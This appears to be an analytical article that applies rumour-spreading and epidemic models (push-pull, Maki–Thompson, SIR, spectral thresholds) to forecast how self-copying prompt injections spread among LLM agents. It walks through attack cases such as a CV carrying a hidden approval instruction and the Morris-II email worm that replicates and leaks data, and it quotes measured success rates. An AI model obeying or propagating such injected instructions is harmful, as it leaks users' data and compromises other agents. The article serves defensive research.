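# Predicting how far an injected instruction spreads among LLM agents with epidemic and gossip models

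## Injected instructions, agent populations and the question of reach

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop with tools. It reads content, picks an action (such as sending an email, editing a file or searching a database), reads the result and picks the next action, often keeping notes in a memory that outlasts the session. When several agents work together, much of what each one reads was written by another agent, so a command that an attacker plants in one agent's input can end up in another's. Epidemiologists model how infections spread, and computer scientists model how updates move through a network. Within limits, the same mathematics can be used to predict how many agents the command reaches and how quickly.

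### Instructions and data in one stream

An injected instruction is text in the content an agent reads that the agent treats as a command, although neither its user nor its operator gave it. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's system, hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it is the kind that matters between agents.

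SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in older software. A visitor types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the query before the visitor's text arrives, so the database cannot treat the text as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to tell code from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) in a sequence, and David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the problem completely.

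*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that marking off untrusted text with delimiters and labels helps but does not create a hard boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of injection is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same vector space, unless the architecture enforces a separation. The proof does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and that rate can fall considerably. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on the company's hardest benchmark of direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model itself. For a forecaster, obedience to an injected instruction is therefore a probability that has to be measured for a given model in a given setting.

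### One agent hijacked, or a chain of them

An ordinary injected instruction targets the agent that reads it, and its effect usually ends with that agent's task. A self-copying instruction also gets the agent to reproduce the instruction in what it writes next. Epidemic models require self-copying instructions. In these models, an infected agent has adopted the instruction and can pass it on, so an agent that only obeys it doesn't count as infected.

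Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested injected instructions with and without self-copying in chains of agents that refined one another's work. When each agent saw only part of the message history, the non-copying version had difficulty spreading past the second agent, while the copying version could spread further. When every agent read the whole history, they all saw the original instruction anyway, but copying still raised the success rate of scams, malware and manipulated content by about 14% with GPT-4o and by 209% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. For data theft, which requires agents with different tools to cooperate, the non-copying version did about 8% better in longer chains with a shared history, probably because copying gave each agent an extra task it could get wrong.

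Suppose a web page contains a harmless instruction for any agent that reads it to end everything it writes with "marmalade" and to pass the instruction along. An office runs three agents: one gathers prices from suppliers' sites, one writes the weekly report and one keeps the calendar.

The price agent reads the page and adopts the request. Its next message to the report agent contains the prices, the word and the request. When the report agent reads that message, this counts as a contact, meaning one occasion on which an agent reads content that another agent produced. The transmission probability is the chance that a contact infects the reader. If the report agent adopts the request too, the instruction has made one hop between agents, by message.

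The report agent saves its report in a shared folder and shuts down. Two days later the calendar agent opens the file to look for deadlines and picks up the injected request. Unlike a message, which reaches only its recipients, a file can infect any agent that opens it for as long as it stays in the folder, even if the agent that wrote it has shut down.

The calendar agent then saves a note of the report, including the request, in its memory. When its session ends, its context (the text available to the model) empties. On Monday a new session searches the memory for deadlines, finds the note and starts signing off with "marmalade" again, this time in messages to colleagues it had not written to before. The memory lengthened the period during which an infected agent could infect others, though it infected no new agent by itself.

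The chain can break at any of these points. The report agent might restate the prices in its own words and lose the request. It might write "marmalade" at the foot of the report but leave the request out, which is adoption without transmission. It might also notice that no user or operator made the request and refuse. That refusal is a case of verification, which means any check that makes an agent reject content, or decline to pass it on, based on its source or truth. A false price would spread without any instruction, because copying prices is the report agent's job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the related point that separating instructions from data would stop many injections but still leave agents open to poisoned data.

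### From network worms to an email worm

Programs that copy themselves from machine to machine are much older than agents. The Morris worm of 1988 was the first to spread across the internet, and ILOVEYOU (2000), Mirai (2016) and WannaCry (2017) followed it. Self-copying moved from programs to plain text in 2023, when Greshake and colleagues had a model read a mock email and send the instruction in it to every contact (*Not what you've signed up for*). They remarked that prompts themselves can be seen as worms.

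Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built such a worm for email, called Morris-II, and measured it. It spreads through assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These assistants store incoming mail, search the store for messages similar to the current one, and give the closest matches to the model as background for a draft. A message containing a self-copying instruction enters the store like any other. When a later search retrieves it, the model may copy the instruction into the draft, along with private details from the user's other mail. The user sends the draft, and the recipient's assistant stores it too.

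This is a "zero-click" attack, because nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that the assistant must still index, retrieve and process the message automatically. The user must also send the draft without removing the copied text, which may be unlikely if they read it first.

The three researchers tested the worm on the Enron email archive, a standard dataset, using 100 messages from each of 20 employees. An attack counted as a success if the assistant retrieved the infected message, copied the instruction and leaked some data. With 20 messages retrieved per draft, this happened in about 20% of replies, so an infected assistant would compromise a new one roughly once in every five emails. Retrieval was the erratic step because it depended on the innocent text around the instruction. When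 the assistant retrieved 70% of its stored messages, the infected one was among them anywhere from 19.5% to 77.1% of the time.

In a separate test, Cohen and colleagues skipped retrieval, gave the message directly to the model and followed it through chains of 20 users. Copying and leaking succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop. After that, the success rate fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how much other mail was in the model's context. They counted only exact copies, so the true rates may have been higher. But the models date from 2024, and all the tests took place in a laboratory.

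The worm's transmission probability is one success in five emails, but how far it would spread also depends on how many different people a user writes to, how many of them have a similar assistant, and how long the message stays in the store. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2025), the version published at the security conference ACM CCS, renames the worm RAGworm and adds that each compromised client compromises 20 new ones within the first one to three days, depending on how many emails its user sends. At one success in five, that would take about a hundred emails to people whose assistants were not yet compromised.

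Self-copying text has since appeared in other settings. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, describes text that agents pass on through ordinary messages and persistent files. A one-paragraph warning cut the spread to near zero in that study, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its own systems, had found self-copying injections that simulated agents wrote into their emails and files. The company saw no effect outside the simulation, Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*.

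### Gossip protocols

Engineers sometimes want text to spread like an infection, and gossip protocols are one way to do this. In a gossip protocol, each node of a network repeatedly exchanges information with a few peers, often chosen at random. Nodes that receive a message pass it on in later exchanges, so after a few rounds nearly every node has it, even though no single node had to contact all the others.

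The classic account is *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989), first presented in 1987. Xerox kept copies of a directory on several hundred servers and had to get each change to all of them. Mailing every change to every server was quick, but mail sometimes got lost and the sender did not always have a full list of servers. A repair step mailed the correct value to every server whenever copies disagreed. For a directory stored at 300 sites, this could generate 90,000 messages a night, far more than the network could carry.

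The solution was random exchange, which Demers and colleagues described in two forms. In anti-entropy, each server regularly picks another at random, compares databases and resolves any differences. Updates eventually reach every server, in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of servers, but comparing whole databases takes a lot of resources. Rumour mongering takes fewer. A server with a new update keeps offering it to random peers and stops once too many of them already have it, so there is some chance that the update misses a few servers.

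The paper borrows its terms from epidemiology. A server that lacks the update is susceptible, one that is spreading it is infective, and one that has it but has stopped spreading it is removed. Doctors try to stop a disease from spreading, but the designers wanted updates to reach every server quickly. They had no reason to make servers check whether an entry was true, so in the basic exchange a server accepts an entry if its timestamp is newer than that of the entry it holds.

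Two 2025 papers propose gossip protocols for LLM agents. *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (Habiba and Khan, 2025) suggests running gossip alongside the existing standards for agent communication: the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets agents delegate tasks. Both standards assume that an agent knows in advance whom to contact. In the paper's small example of gossip, one agent tells two others a piece of news, those two tell a fourth, and after two rounds all four have it.

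Khan, Habiba and Khan (2025), in *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI*, develop the idea into a full communication layer and illustrate it with a factory. An inspection agent notices a jump in defects at one workstation and tells a randomly chosen peer. Within a few rounds, the assembly arm has slowed down, deliveries take another route and the planning agent has changed its schedule. The layer spreads the alert faster because it carries a high-severity flag, and the agents in the example act on it without checking it. The layer would also spread an injected instruction faster if it carried the same flag.

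Both papers acknowledge the danger. Habiba and Khan write that gossip spreads malicious content as readily as true content, and they suggest that agents sign their messages and wait for several independent peers to confirm a claim before acting on it. These remedies are weaker than they look against a self-copying instruction. A signature establishes who sent a message, but an infected agent signs with its own valid key. Confirmation by several peers fails when those peers got the text from one another. Khan and colleagues concede that their layer assumes honest participants and that a single malicious agent could sway the whole population if nobody validates updates. They describe experiments but report no results, so gossip among LLM agents remains an untested design. The mathematics of gossip is still useful wherever agents pass text to one another in a roughly random pattern, even if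 nobody planned it as gossip.

### The reproduction number and what a forecast can state

The central quantity in epidemic models is the reproduction number R, the average number of agents that one infected agent infects over its whole infectious period while nearly all others are uninfected. Suppose one agent in a group of ten is infected, and any infected agent's output reaches four of the other nine before someone clears its context. If each contact infects the reader with probability 0.5, R is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The first agent infects two others on average, and those two infect nearly three more between them (fewer than four because their contacts overlap and some already carry the instruction). The instruction soon reaches most of the group. If the probability is 0.1, R is 0.4. The first agent then infects nobody 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and the average chain ends with fewer than two agents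 infected, counting the first.

The epidemic threshold, usually R = 1, lies between the two cases. Spread from a few agents dies out below the threshold, while a large outbreak is possible but not certain above it. With R at 2, there is still a 1 in 16 chance that the first agent infects none of its four contacts. Growth also slows as infected agents increasingly write to agents that already carry the instruction. Once six of the ten are infected, a newly infected agent has on average fewer than two clean readers among its four, and infects about 0.9 of them. The threshold is rather blurred in a group of ten, because chance in the first few contacts can decide the outcome, but it becomes sharper as the population grows.

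Lee and Tiwari saw injected text both spread and die out in a simulated town where agents met in random pairs and talked. In one version, the text also raised the importance rating that governs which memories an agent recalls. All ten agents were infected by turn 4.7, and a town of 50 took a little over twice as long. Without the raised rating, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. The two versions had the same population and pattern of meetings but differed in whether agents kept recalling the text.

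A forecast can state four things about such a spread:

- The chance of an outbreak is the probability that one infected agent sets off a large chain, where otherwise the instruction would die out after a few contacts.
- Reach is the fraction of the population infected at any time during an outbreak. An agent that someone has since cleaned still counts.
- Speed is the time the instruction takes to get to a given number of agents, in hours, turns or emails.
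- Depth is the number of hops from the first infected agent to the last, and it matters because copies can degrade along the way, as they did after the eleventh hop in the email experiments.

The four measures do not always rise together. One agent that writes to everybody can infect a whole office in a single hop, giving full reach at a depth of one. An instruction that passes down a line of twenty agents goes deep but spreads slowly, and it stops permanently at the first agent that fails to copy it.

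## Rumour-spreading results for gossip networks

The simplest model assumes that every agent that receives an instruction adopts it and keeps passing it on. Computer scientists and mathematicians have studied this case as rumour spreading since the 1980s, because it describes how an update moves through a gossip protocol. Their results give the time until every node has the update. Other rumour models let nodes stop spreading, and the stopping rule determines whether there is an epidemic threshold.

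### Push, pull and push-pull

*Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited* (Doerr and Kostrygin, 2023) defines three rules for spreading a rumour in rounds among n nodes, any of which can call any other. Under push, every node that knows the rumour calls a random node each round and passes it on. Under pull, every node that lacks the rumour calls a random node each round and learns the rumour if that node knows it. Under push-pull, every node calls a random node each round, and if either of the two knows the rumour, both know it after the call. Among LLM agents, sending a message is a push, and opening a shared file or searching a common memory is a pull.

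Under push, the number of informed nodes nearly doubles each round at first, because in a large network an early call nearly always reaches an uninformed node. Continued doubling would cover the network in log₂ n rounds, but growth slows as more calls go to nodes that are already informed. If a share u of the nodes is still uninformed, the other (1 − u)n nodes make one call each, and a given uninformed node receives none of those calls with a probability close to e^(−(1−u)). The uninformed share after the round is therefore about u·e^(u−1). Once u is small, each round divides it by about e (2.7), so reaching the last nodes takes roughly another ln n rounds, for a total of about log₂ n + ln n.

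Frieze and Grimmett proved in 1985 that the number of rounds is log₂ n + ln n to leading order, and Pittel showed in 1987 that the error hardly grows with n. Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser (2020) showed in *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph* that the average is log₂ n + ln n + 1.18 rounds. The standard deviation is about 1.3 rounds for any large n.

For n = 1,000, the sum is 9.97 + 6.91 + 1.18, or about 18 rounds. Applying the formula for u round by round gives about 117 informed nodes after seven rounds, 560 after ten and 950 after thirteen. Reaching the last 50 nodes takes five more rounds. If each infected agent messaged one random agent an hour, and every recipient adopted the instruction, all 1,000 agents would have it in about 18 hours. Reaching 10,000 agents would take less than six hours longer.

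Pull starts less predictably than push because the first informed node has to wait for a call, and in any round there is a 37% chance that nobody calls it. But pull finishes much faster. A node stays uninformed only if it calls another uninformed node, so the uninformed share falls from u to u² each round. Starting with 10% uninformed, two rounds of pull leave 0.01%, while two rounds of push leave about 1.6%. Push-pull both starts and finishes quickly. In the early rounds, each informed node makes one call and receives one on average, so the number of informed nodes roughly triples each round.

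The formulas of Doerr and Kostrygin, which are exact up to an additive constant, give these values for 1,000 nodes:

| Rule | Rounds if every call succeeds | Rounds if half the calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 17 | 31 |
| Pull | 13 | 27 |
| Push-pull | 9 | 16 |

The right-hand column matters most for agents, because an injected instruction seldom infects every agent that reads it. If each call succeeds with probability p, push takes about log₁₊ₚ n + (1/p) ln n rounds. For 1,000 nodes at p = 0.1, that is 142 rounds, about eight times as many as when every call succeeds, but the rumour still reaches every node.

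This result holds only if informed nodes never stop calling and each call has an independent chance of passing on the rumour, so a node that missed it nine times may well catch it on the tenth call. An agent that rejects the instruction on principle breaks the second condition, because repeating the message will not infect it.

### Message counts and the shape of the network

Push wastes messages near the end, when almost every node is calling and almost every call goes to a node that already knows the rumour. For 1,000 nodes, the same round-by-round calculation gives about 7,900 messages to inform 999 recipients. Karp, Schindelhauer and colleagues (2000), in *Randomized Rumor Spreading*, proved that push needs on the order of n log n messages, whereas push-pull needs only on the order of n log log n, because the squaring of u shortens the final phase. They also proved that no protocol in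 which nodes ignore their partners' addresses can improve on n log log n.

Push-pull's saving in messages is large only in very large networks. At n = 1,000, it still sends about 5,300 messages, even if it stops at the right moment. Karp and colleagues point out that a simple version leaves a constant fraction of nodes uninformed if it stops somewhat early and loses the saving if it stops late, so they designed a distributed stopping rule. Doerr and Kostrygin found that a constant rate of failed calls raises the number of messages back to the order of n log n. So an instruction that infects only some of its readers generates more messages that a monitor could inspect.

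Random calling is also hard to disrupt. Karp and colleagues note that if someone disables F nodes without knowing which calls the others will make, the number of nodes that miss the rumour is only proportional to F. Shutting down ten agents out of 1,000 would therefore protect few of the other 990 from an injected instruction.

The results so far assume that any node can call any other. In real networks, the speed depends on bottlenecks, which are measured by conductance. For any group of nodes, consider the ratio of the number of links leaving the group to the total number of link ends belonging to its members. The conductance φ of the network is the smallest such ratio over all groups that hold at most half of the link ends. Chierichetti, Giakkoupis and colleagues (2019) proved in *Rumor Spreading and Conductance* that push-pull informs every node within a number of rounds on the order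 of (log n)/φ. No better bound is possible from n and φ alone.

The bound can be very loose for a particular network. Suppose there are two teams of 50 agents, with links between all agents on the same team and a single link between the teams. The ratio for one team is 1 link out of 2,451 link ends, so (log n)/φ is more than 11,000 rounds before the constant factor. But each of the two linked agents picks the other about once in 50 rounds, so if either can pass the rumour to the other whenever one picks the other, it would cross after about 25 rounds on average. Conductance is useful for finding where spread will slow down, but forecasting the delay requires the actual contact rates on the links.

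The direction of contact matters greatly in a star, where one central node is linked to all the others. A star's conductance is as high as it can be, and push-pull finishes in at most two rounds because every outer node calls the centre. Chierichetti and colleagues show that push alone needs at least n − 1 rounds, because the centre can tell only one node per round. With 999 outer nodes, the average is close to 7,500 rounds, because the centre picks nodes at random and often repeats them. Many agent systems have this shape, with an orchestrator that hands out tasks to workers. If the workers all read a shared plan that the orchestrator maintains, an instruction in the plan reaches them almost at once. If the orchestrator briefs one randomly chosen worker at a time, the same instruction takes far longer to spread. An orchestrator that writes to all workers at once falls outside the push model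 and spreads the instruction as fast as a shared plan does.

### Rumours that go stale

The time bounds above apply to Xerox's anti-entropy because its servers never stop exchanging updates. In rumour mongering, each server eventually stops spreading a given update.

Demers and colleagues modelled the loss of interest with a single number, k. Whenever a spreading server calls one that already has the update, it stops with probability 1/k. They found that the share s of servers that never get the update solves

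s = e^(−(k+1)(1−s)).

At k = 1, about 20% of servers miss the update, and at k = 2 about 6% do.

Daley and Kendall introduced a model of gossip among people in 1964, and Maki and Thompson published a variant in 1973. Both divide a population into ignorants, who have not heard the rumour, spreaders, who are telling it, and stiflers, who know it but have stopped telling it. An ignorant who meets a spreader becomes a spreader, and a spreader who meets someone who already knows the rumour becomes a stifler. When two spreaders meet, both become stiflers in the Daley–Kendall model, but only the one who started the conversation does in the Maki–Thompson model.

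The final reach of a Maki–Thompson rumour follows from two equations. Let s be the share of ignorants and i the share of spreaders. Each spreader makes c contacts per unit of time. Let a be the rate at which contacts with ignorants turn them into spreaders, and b the rate at which contacts with informed people make the caller stop. Then

ds/dt = −a·c·s·i

di/dt = a·c·s·i − b·c·i·(1 − s).

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time, along with c:

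di/ds = −(1 + b/a) + (b/a)/s.

At the start almost everyone is ignorant, so s = 1 and i = 0. Integrating from there gives

i = (1 + b/a)(1 − s) + (b/a) ln s.

The rumour ends when i returns to zero. Writing r = 1 − s for the share that has heard it by then, the condition becomes

r = 1 − e^(−(1 + a/b)r).

Rumour mongering follows the same equation, with a/b = k. When a = b, the solution is r = 0.797, which leaves 20.3% uninformed. According to *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (2025), Maki and Thompson first arrived at a different value, and Sudbury corrected it by proving that the uninformed share converges to 0.203 as the population size n grows. The result of a single run still varies by chance, but *Moderate deviations for the Maki–Thompson rumour model* (2026) shows that this variation shrinks as 1/√n.

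Moreno, Nekovee and Pacheco (2004), in *Dynamics of Rumor Spreading in Complex Networks*, compared the equation with simulations on a network of 10,000 nodes with an average of six neighbours each. When the spreading and stopping rates were equal, the simulated rumour reached 81.3% of the nodes, while the equation predicted 79.7%. When the stopping rate was halved, the rumour reached 96.2%, while the equation predicted 94.0%. The equation therefore works reasonably well on a network far sparser than the one it assumes, at least when spreading is no slower than stopping.

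Demers and colleagues also found that when servers push a rumour to random partners and send m messages each on average, a given server misses all of them with probability close to e^(−m). This holds however the servers decide when to stop, provided that m varies little between runs, so leaving out fewer than 0.1% of servers takes about seven messages per server. In simulations with 1,000 servers, each of which stopped after five unnecessary calls, the servers sent 6.7 messages each on average, and the rumour missed 0.12% of them. If agents mix randomly, a forecaster who can count the copies of an injected instruction can use the same formula to estimate how many agents no copy has reached.

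Demers and colleagues proposed occasionally running anti-entropy as a backup to rumour mongering, to reach servers that the rumour had missed, as Xerox already did with direct mail. Both forms of gossip make deletion difficult, because a server that erases an entry will receive it again from a server that still has it. Demers and colleagues therefore used "death certificates", dated records of deletion that spread like any other update and cancelled older copies on contact. An operator who clears an injected instruction from one agent's memory faces the same problem while copies remain in shared files or in other agents. Death certificates work because every server keeps the entry with the newest timestamp. Language models follow no such rule, so agents may or may not heed a notice telling them to ignore the instruction.

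### Why the threshold disappears, and how forgetting restores it

In the equation for r, the factor 1 + a/b is greater than 1 however slow the spreading is. The equation has a solution above zero whenever this factor exceeds 1, so the predicted reach is never zero. Moreno and colleagues concluded that there is no "rumor threshold". Epidemic models, by contrast, usually have a threshold at R = 1.

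A spreader stops only after meeting someone who already knows the rumour, and at the beginning hardly anyone does. In a large, well-mixed population, the first spreaders can therefore fail to convince dozens of listeners and still carry on until they succeed. The number of people each of them informs has no fixed limit, so R grows with the population and always ends up above 1.

Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues (2007), in *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks*, added a second way to stop. Spreaders also forget the rumour, or lose the will to tell it, at a rate d that does not depend on whom they meet. The final reach then solves r = 1 − e^(−εr), with

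ε = (a + b)c/(bc + d).

This ε exceeds 1 only if ac/d exceeds 1. While almost everyone else is still ignorant, a spreader informs an average of ac/d people before forgetting, so ac/d is the reproduction number R. R does not depend on the stopping rate b because stopping on contact requires two informed people to meet. When the rumour is new, this is much rarer than forgetting, which removes spreaders in proportion to their number.

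Suppose an infected agent writes to four others an hour and each message infects its reader with probability 0.1, so the agent infects 0.4 others an hour. If its session lasts two hours on average and the instruction disappears with it, ac/d is 0.8 and the instruction dies out. If sessions last five hours, the ratio is 2 and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents. If agents also stop spreading the instruction with probability 0.1 whenever they write to a colleague that already carries it, the ratio is still 2, so an outbreak is still possible, but its reach drops to 45%.

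The Xerox simulations had shown the same effect two decades earlier, though Demers and colleagues did not describe it as a threshold. In their blind variant, a server stops with probability 1/k after each call, whether or not the other server already had the update. It makes k calls on average, and early in the spread nearly all of them reach a server without the update, so R is k. The same calculation for this rule gives s = e^(−k(1−s)), with k in the exponent instead of k + 1. At k = 2 the simulated update missed 20% of the 1,000 servers, the same share that the original rule's formula gives at k = 1. At k = 1 it missed 96%, because each server passed the update to exactly one other and stopped. The update therefore travelled in a single line, which ended after about 40 servers when it reached one that already had it.

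In the model of Nekovee and colleagues, a spreader who forgets the rumour never spreads it again, but some other models let people who forget become ignorant again, so they can hear the rumour and spread it a second time. On a long line of people who talk only to their neighbours, a classic Maki–Thompson rumour always dies out, but *Critical behavior of stochastic rumors on the one-dimensional integer lattice* (2026) proves that in two versions with forgetting, the rumour can survive if it spreads fast enough. This is probably because people who have forgotten the rumour can be told it again. Similarly, an agent that starts a new session with an empty context but reads the same shared folder can receive an injected instruction again.

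### Thresholds in sparse networks

The result that there is no threshold applies to populations in which everyone can meet everyone. Ferraz de Arruda, Jeub and colleagues (2021), in *From subcritical behavior to elusive transitions in rumor models*, simulated the Maki–Thompson model on networks where each node has ten neighbours. When spreading was slow enough, the share of nodes that heard the rumour shrank towards zero as the network grew, which is what happens below a threshold. The equations don't predict this because they treat the states of neighbouring nodes as independent. A spreader always has at least one neighbour who already knows the rumour, the one who told it, and each neighbour it informs makes its next call more likely to be its last. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues derived a condition from this that puts the threshold for ten neighbours at a/b ≈ 0.19. Equal rates give a/b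 = 1, far above that threshold, which helps to explain why the equation did well in the simulations of Moreno and colleagues.

A rumour below this threshold can still last a long time. A lone spreader cannot stop until it has informed another node, so the slower the spreading, the longer the rumour lasts, even if only two nodes ever hear it.

For agents, the more useful case is one where only some of those who hear a rumour go on to spread it. *Limit theorems for a general stochastic rumour model* (2010) covers this case in a well-mixed population, where each listener becomes a spreader with probability p and otherwise a stifler. At equal rates, the factor in the equation for r becomes 1 + p, which is still above 1, so there is no strict threshold. But the outbreak is small at p = 0.1, where about 18% of the population hears the rumour and fewer than 2% ever spread it.

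In a sparse network, a threshold for p does appear. *Critical thresholds in stochastic rumors on trees* (Puerres, Junior and Rodriguez, 2025) calculates it exactly for an infinite tree, a network without loops, in which every node has the same number of neighbours. With ten neighbours, a spreader's first call has a 1 in 10 chance of going back to the node that told it, which ends its spreading. The chance rises to 2 in 10 after it has informed one neighbour, 3 in 10 after two, and so on. On average it informs 2.66 others before it stops, so the rumour dies out unless at least 1/2.66 of the listeners, or 38%, become spreaders. With 100 neighbours the threshold is 9%, and it keeps falling roughly as one over the square root of the number of neighbours. Trees are a special case, but many large networks look like trees close to any given node. *Phase transition for the Maki-Thompson rumour model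 on a small-world network* (2017) proves that a threshold also exists in networks that combine local links with random shortcuts.

In calculations by Nekovee and colleagues for networks of a million nodes, hubs gave a rumour a faster start, but their effect on its final reach depended on how nodes stopped spreading it. When nodes stopped only by forgetting, the rumour reached half of the nodes almost twice as fast with hubs as without, and it reached more nodes in the end. When nodes stopped only after contacting another node that already had the rumour, it reached fewer nodes with hubs, because the hubs received it early, became stiflers and then blocked the routes through them.

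### Which agent systems fit

If every recipient keeps forwarding an instruction, it eventually reaches every connected agent, and the push and pull formulas give the time this takes. A gossip layer like the one Habiba and Khan propose would come close to these conditions if agents accepted whatever arrived. So would agents that keep reading and rewriting a shared memory. Of the systems researchers have tested, the closest match is the simulated town where agents met in random pairs, in the version where infected agents kept recalling the text.

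In most agent systems today, agents do not contact each other at random. Under the Model Context Protocol, for example, exchanges start from a central orchestrator, as Habiba and Khan point out. In such systems, which agents read each other's messages depends on how the work is divided. A formula that contains only n will usually overestimate or underestimate the spread, as the star shows, so the forecaster needs a map of the actual contacts.

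LLM agents also generate new text each time they post, so they don't forward updates automatically, whereas a Xerox server stored an update exactly as it arrived. In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents* (2025), each agent reads its own and its neighbours' earlier posts, writes a new post and updates a score for how far it believes each rumour. Its post can therefore omit a rumour it believes or mention one it doesn't. Khan and colleagues also require the agents on their gossip layer to tell useful updates from noise and avoid passing on misleading ones. An agent that did this reliably would be verifying updates, and the model has to represent that verification as a probability.

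The stopping rule fits LLM agents worst. A Maki–Thompson spreader stops because it finds out that its contact already knows the rumour, but an infected agent rarely finds this out. If the report agent from the earlier example writes to a colleague that already signs off with "marmalade", nothing in the exchange makes it stop unless the messaging layer filters out duplicates. It continues until its session ends, someone cleans its memory or the text drops out of its context. All three count as forgetting in the sense of Nekovee and colleagues, and their rate depends little on how many other agents are infected. So for most agents in use today, the first thing to estimate is whether an infected agent infects more than one other before it forgets.

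## Epidemic thresholds on networks

In an epidemic model, the recovery rate does not depend on how many others are infected, like the forgetting rate in the rumour model of Nekovee and colleagues. Epidemic models therefore have a threshold even when anyone can meet anyone, and much of the theory is about how the contact network changes that threshold.

### SIR and SIS

The SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infective and removed individuals. Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, credits it to Lowell Reed and Wade Hampton Frost, who formulated it in the 1920s but never published it. Each infected individual makes infectious contacts at rate β with people chosen at random, and recovers at rate γ. After that it can neither catch the disease nor pass it on. If s, i and r are the shares of the population in the three states, then

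ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi.

While nearly everyone is susceptible, an infected individual infects β/γ others before it recovers, so R = β/γ. For agents, β is the number of contacts per hour multiplied by the transmission probability.

In the SIS model, individuals who recover become susceptible again, and R is still β/γ. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008) compares SIR to mumps and SIS to flu. An SIR outbreak ends when too few susceptible individuals remain, and the model predicts the total share infected. Above the threshold, an SIS infection settles at the level where new infections balance recoveries, which is a share 1 − 1/R of a well-mixed population. At R = 2, an SIR outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents in total, while an SIS infection keeps about half of them infected at any time. An SIS infection in a finite population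 also ends eventually, when every infected agent happens to recover before infecting another, but Chakrabarti and colleagues note that this can take as long as the age of the universe.

If an operator cleans infected agents and gives them a filter that recognises the instruction, SIR is the better model. If agents restart with an empty context and keep reading each other's files, SIS is closer.

### Whether a chain dies out

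Early in an outbreak, infected agents rarely contact one another, so each of them starts a separate chain of infections. Mathematicians call this a branching process. Let p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that an infected agent infects no other agent, one, two and so on. Let q be the probability that the chain started by one agent eventually dies out. If the agent infects j others, all j of their chains must die out too, which has probability q^j. Adding up the cases gives

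q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + …

The value q = 1 always solves this equation. When R is 1 or less, it is the only solution (unless every agent infects exactly one other), so the chain is certain to die out. When R is above 1, the equation also has a smaller solution, which is the extinction probability.

Below the threshold, the first agent infects R others on average, those infect R² more, and so on. The expected size of the outbreak is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), which at R = 0.9 is ten agents, including the first. Few chains end near this average, though. If the number of agents each one infects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption when infections happen independently and at a steady rate, then 41% of first agents infect nobody and more than half of all chains end with one or two agents, but about 4% reach 50. An operator who finds 50 infected agents therefore can't conclude that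 R is above 1.

For a Poisson distribution, the equation becomes q = e^(−R(1−q)). The extinction probability q is 0.69 at R = 1.2 and 0.20 at R = 2. At R = 1.2, the chains that die out contain fewer than six agents on average.

### How far an outbreak goes

Dividing the first SIR equation by the third gives ds/dr = −Rs. If almost everyone is susceptible at the start, it follows that s = e^(−Rr). At the end nobody is infected, so s = 1 − r, and the final reach solves

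r = 1 − e^(−Rr).

This is the Maki–Thompson equation with R in place of 1 + a/b. Unlike 1 + a/b, R can be below 1, in which case r = 0 is the only solution.

An outbreak reaches 31% of the population at R = 1.2 and 80% at R = 2. Just above the threshold, a small error in R greatly changes the predicted reach, which is 18% at R = 1.1 and 42% at R = 1.3.

If the number of agents that each infected agent infects follows a Poisson distribution, substituting r = 1 − q turns the extinction equation into the final-size equation. At R = 1.2, the chance that one infected agent starts a large outbreak is therefore 31%, the same as the share of agents that a large outbreak infects. In a population of 1,000, about seven in ten introductions end after a handful of infections, and the other three reach around 310 agents each. The average is about 100 agents, but hardly any outbreak is close to that size.

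### The spectral threshold

In a fixed network, an agent can infect only its neighbours. The adjacency matrix of a network has a 1 for every pair of agents with a link between them and a 0 for every other pair. Powers of this matrix count the routes through the network, and the number of routes with h hops grows roughly as ρ^h, where ρ is the spectral radius. Suppose an infected agent infects each neighbour at rate β (now a rate per link) and recovers at rate γ. An SIS infection then dies out quickly if

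β/γ < 1/ρ.

Chakrabarti and colleagues first published this condition in 2003. They derived it by treating the states of neighbouring nodes as independent, and tested it on six networks of between 256 and about 34,000 nodes, starting with every node infected. The infection died out when βρ/γ was below 1 and survived when it was above 1.

One of the six networks was built from the Enron email archive, which also supplied the messages in the Morris-II tests. It contains 33,696 addresses with an average of 21.5 correspondents each, but its spectral radius is 118 because some addresses have far more correspondents than others. The spectral threshold for β/γ is therefore 0.0084. Using only the average number of correspondents would give a threshold of 1/21.5, or 0.047, which is more than five times too high.

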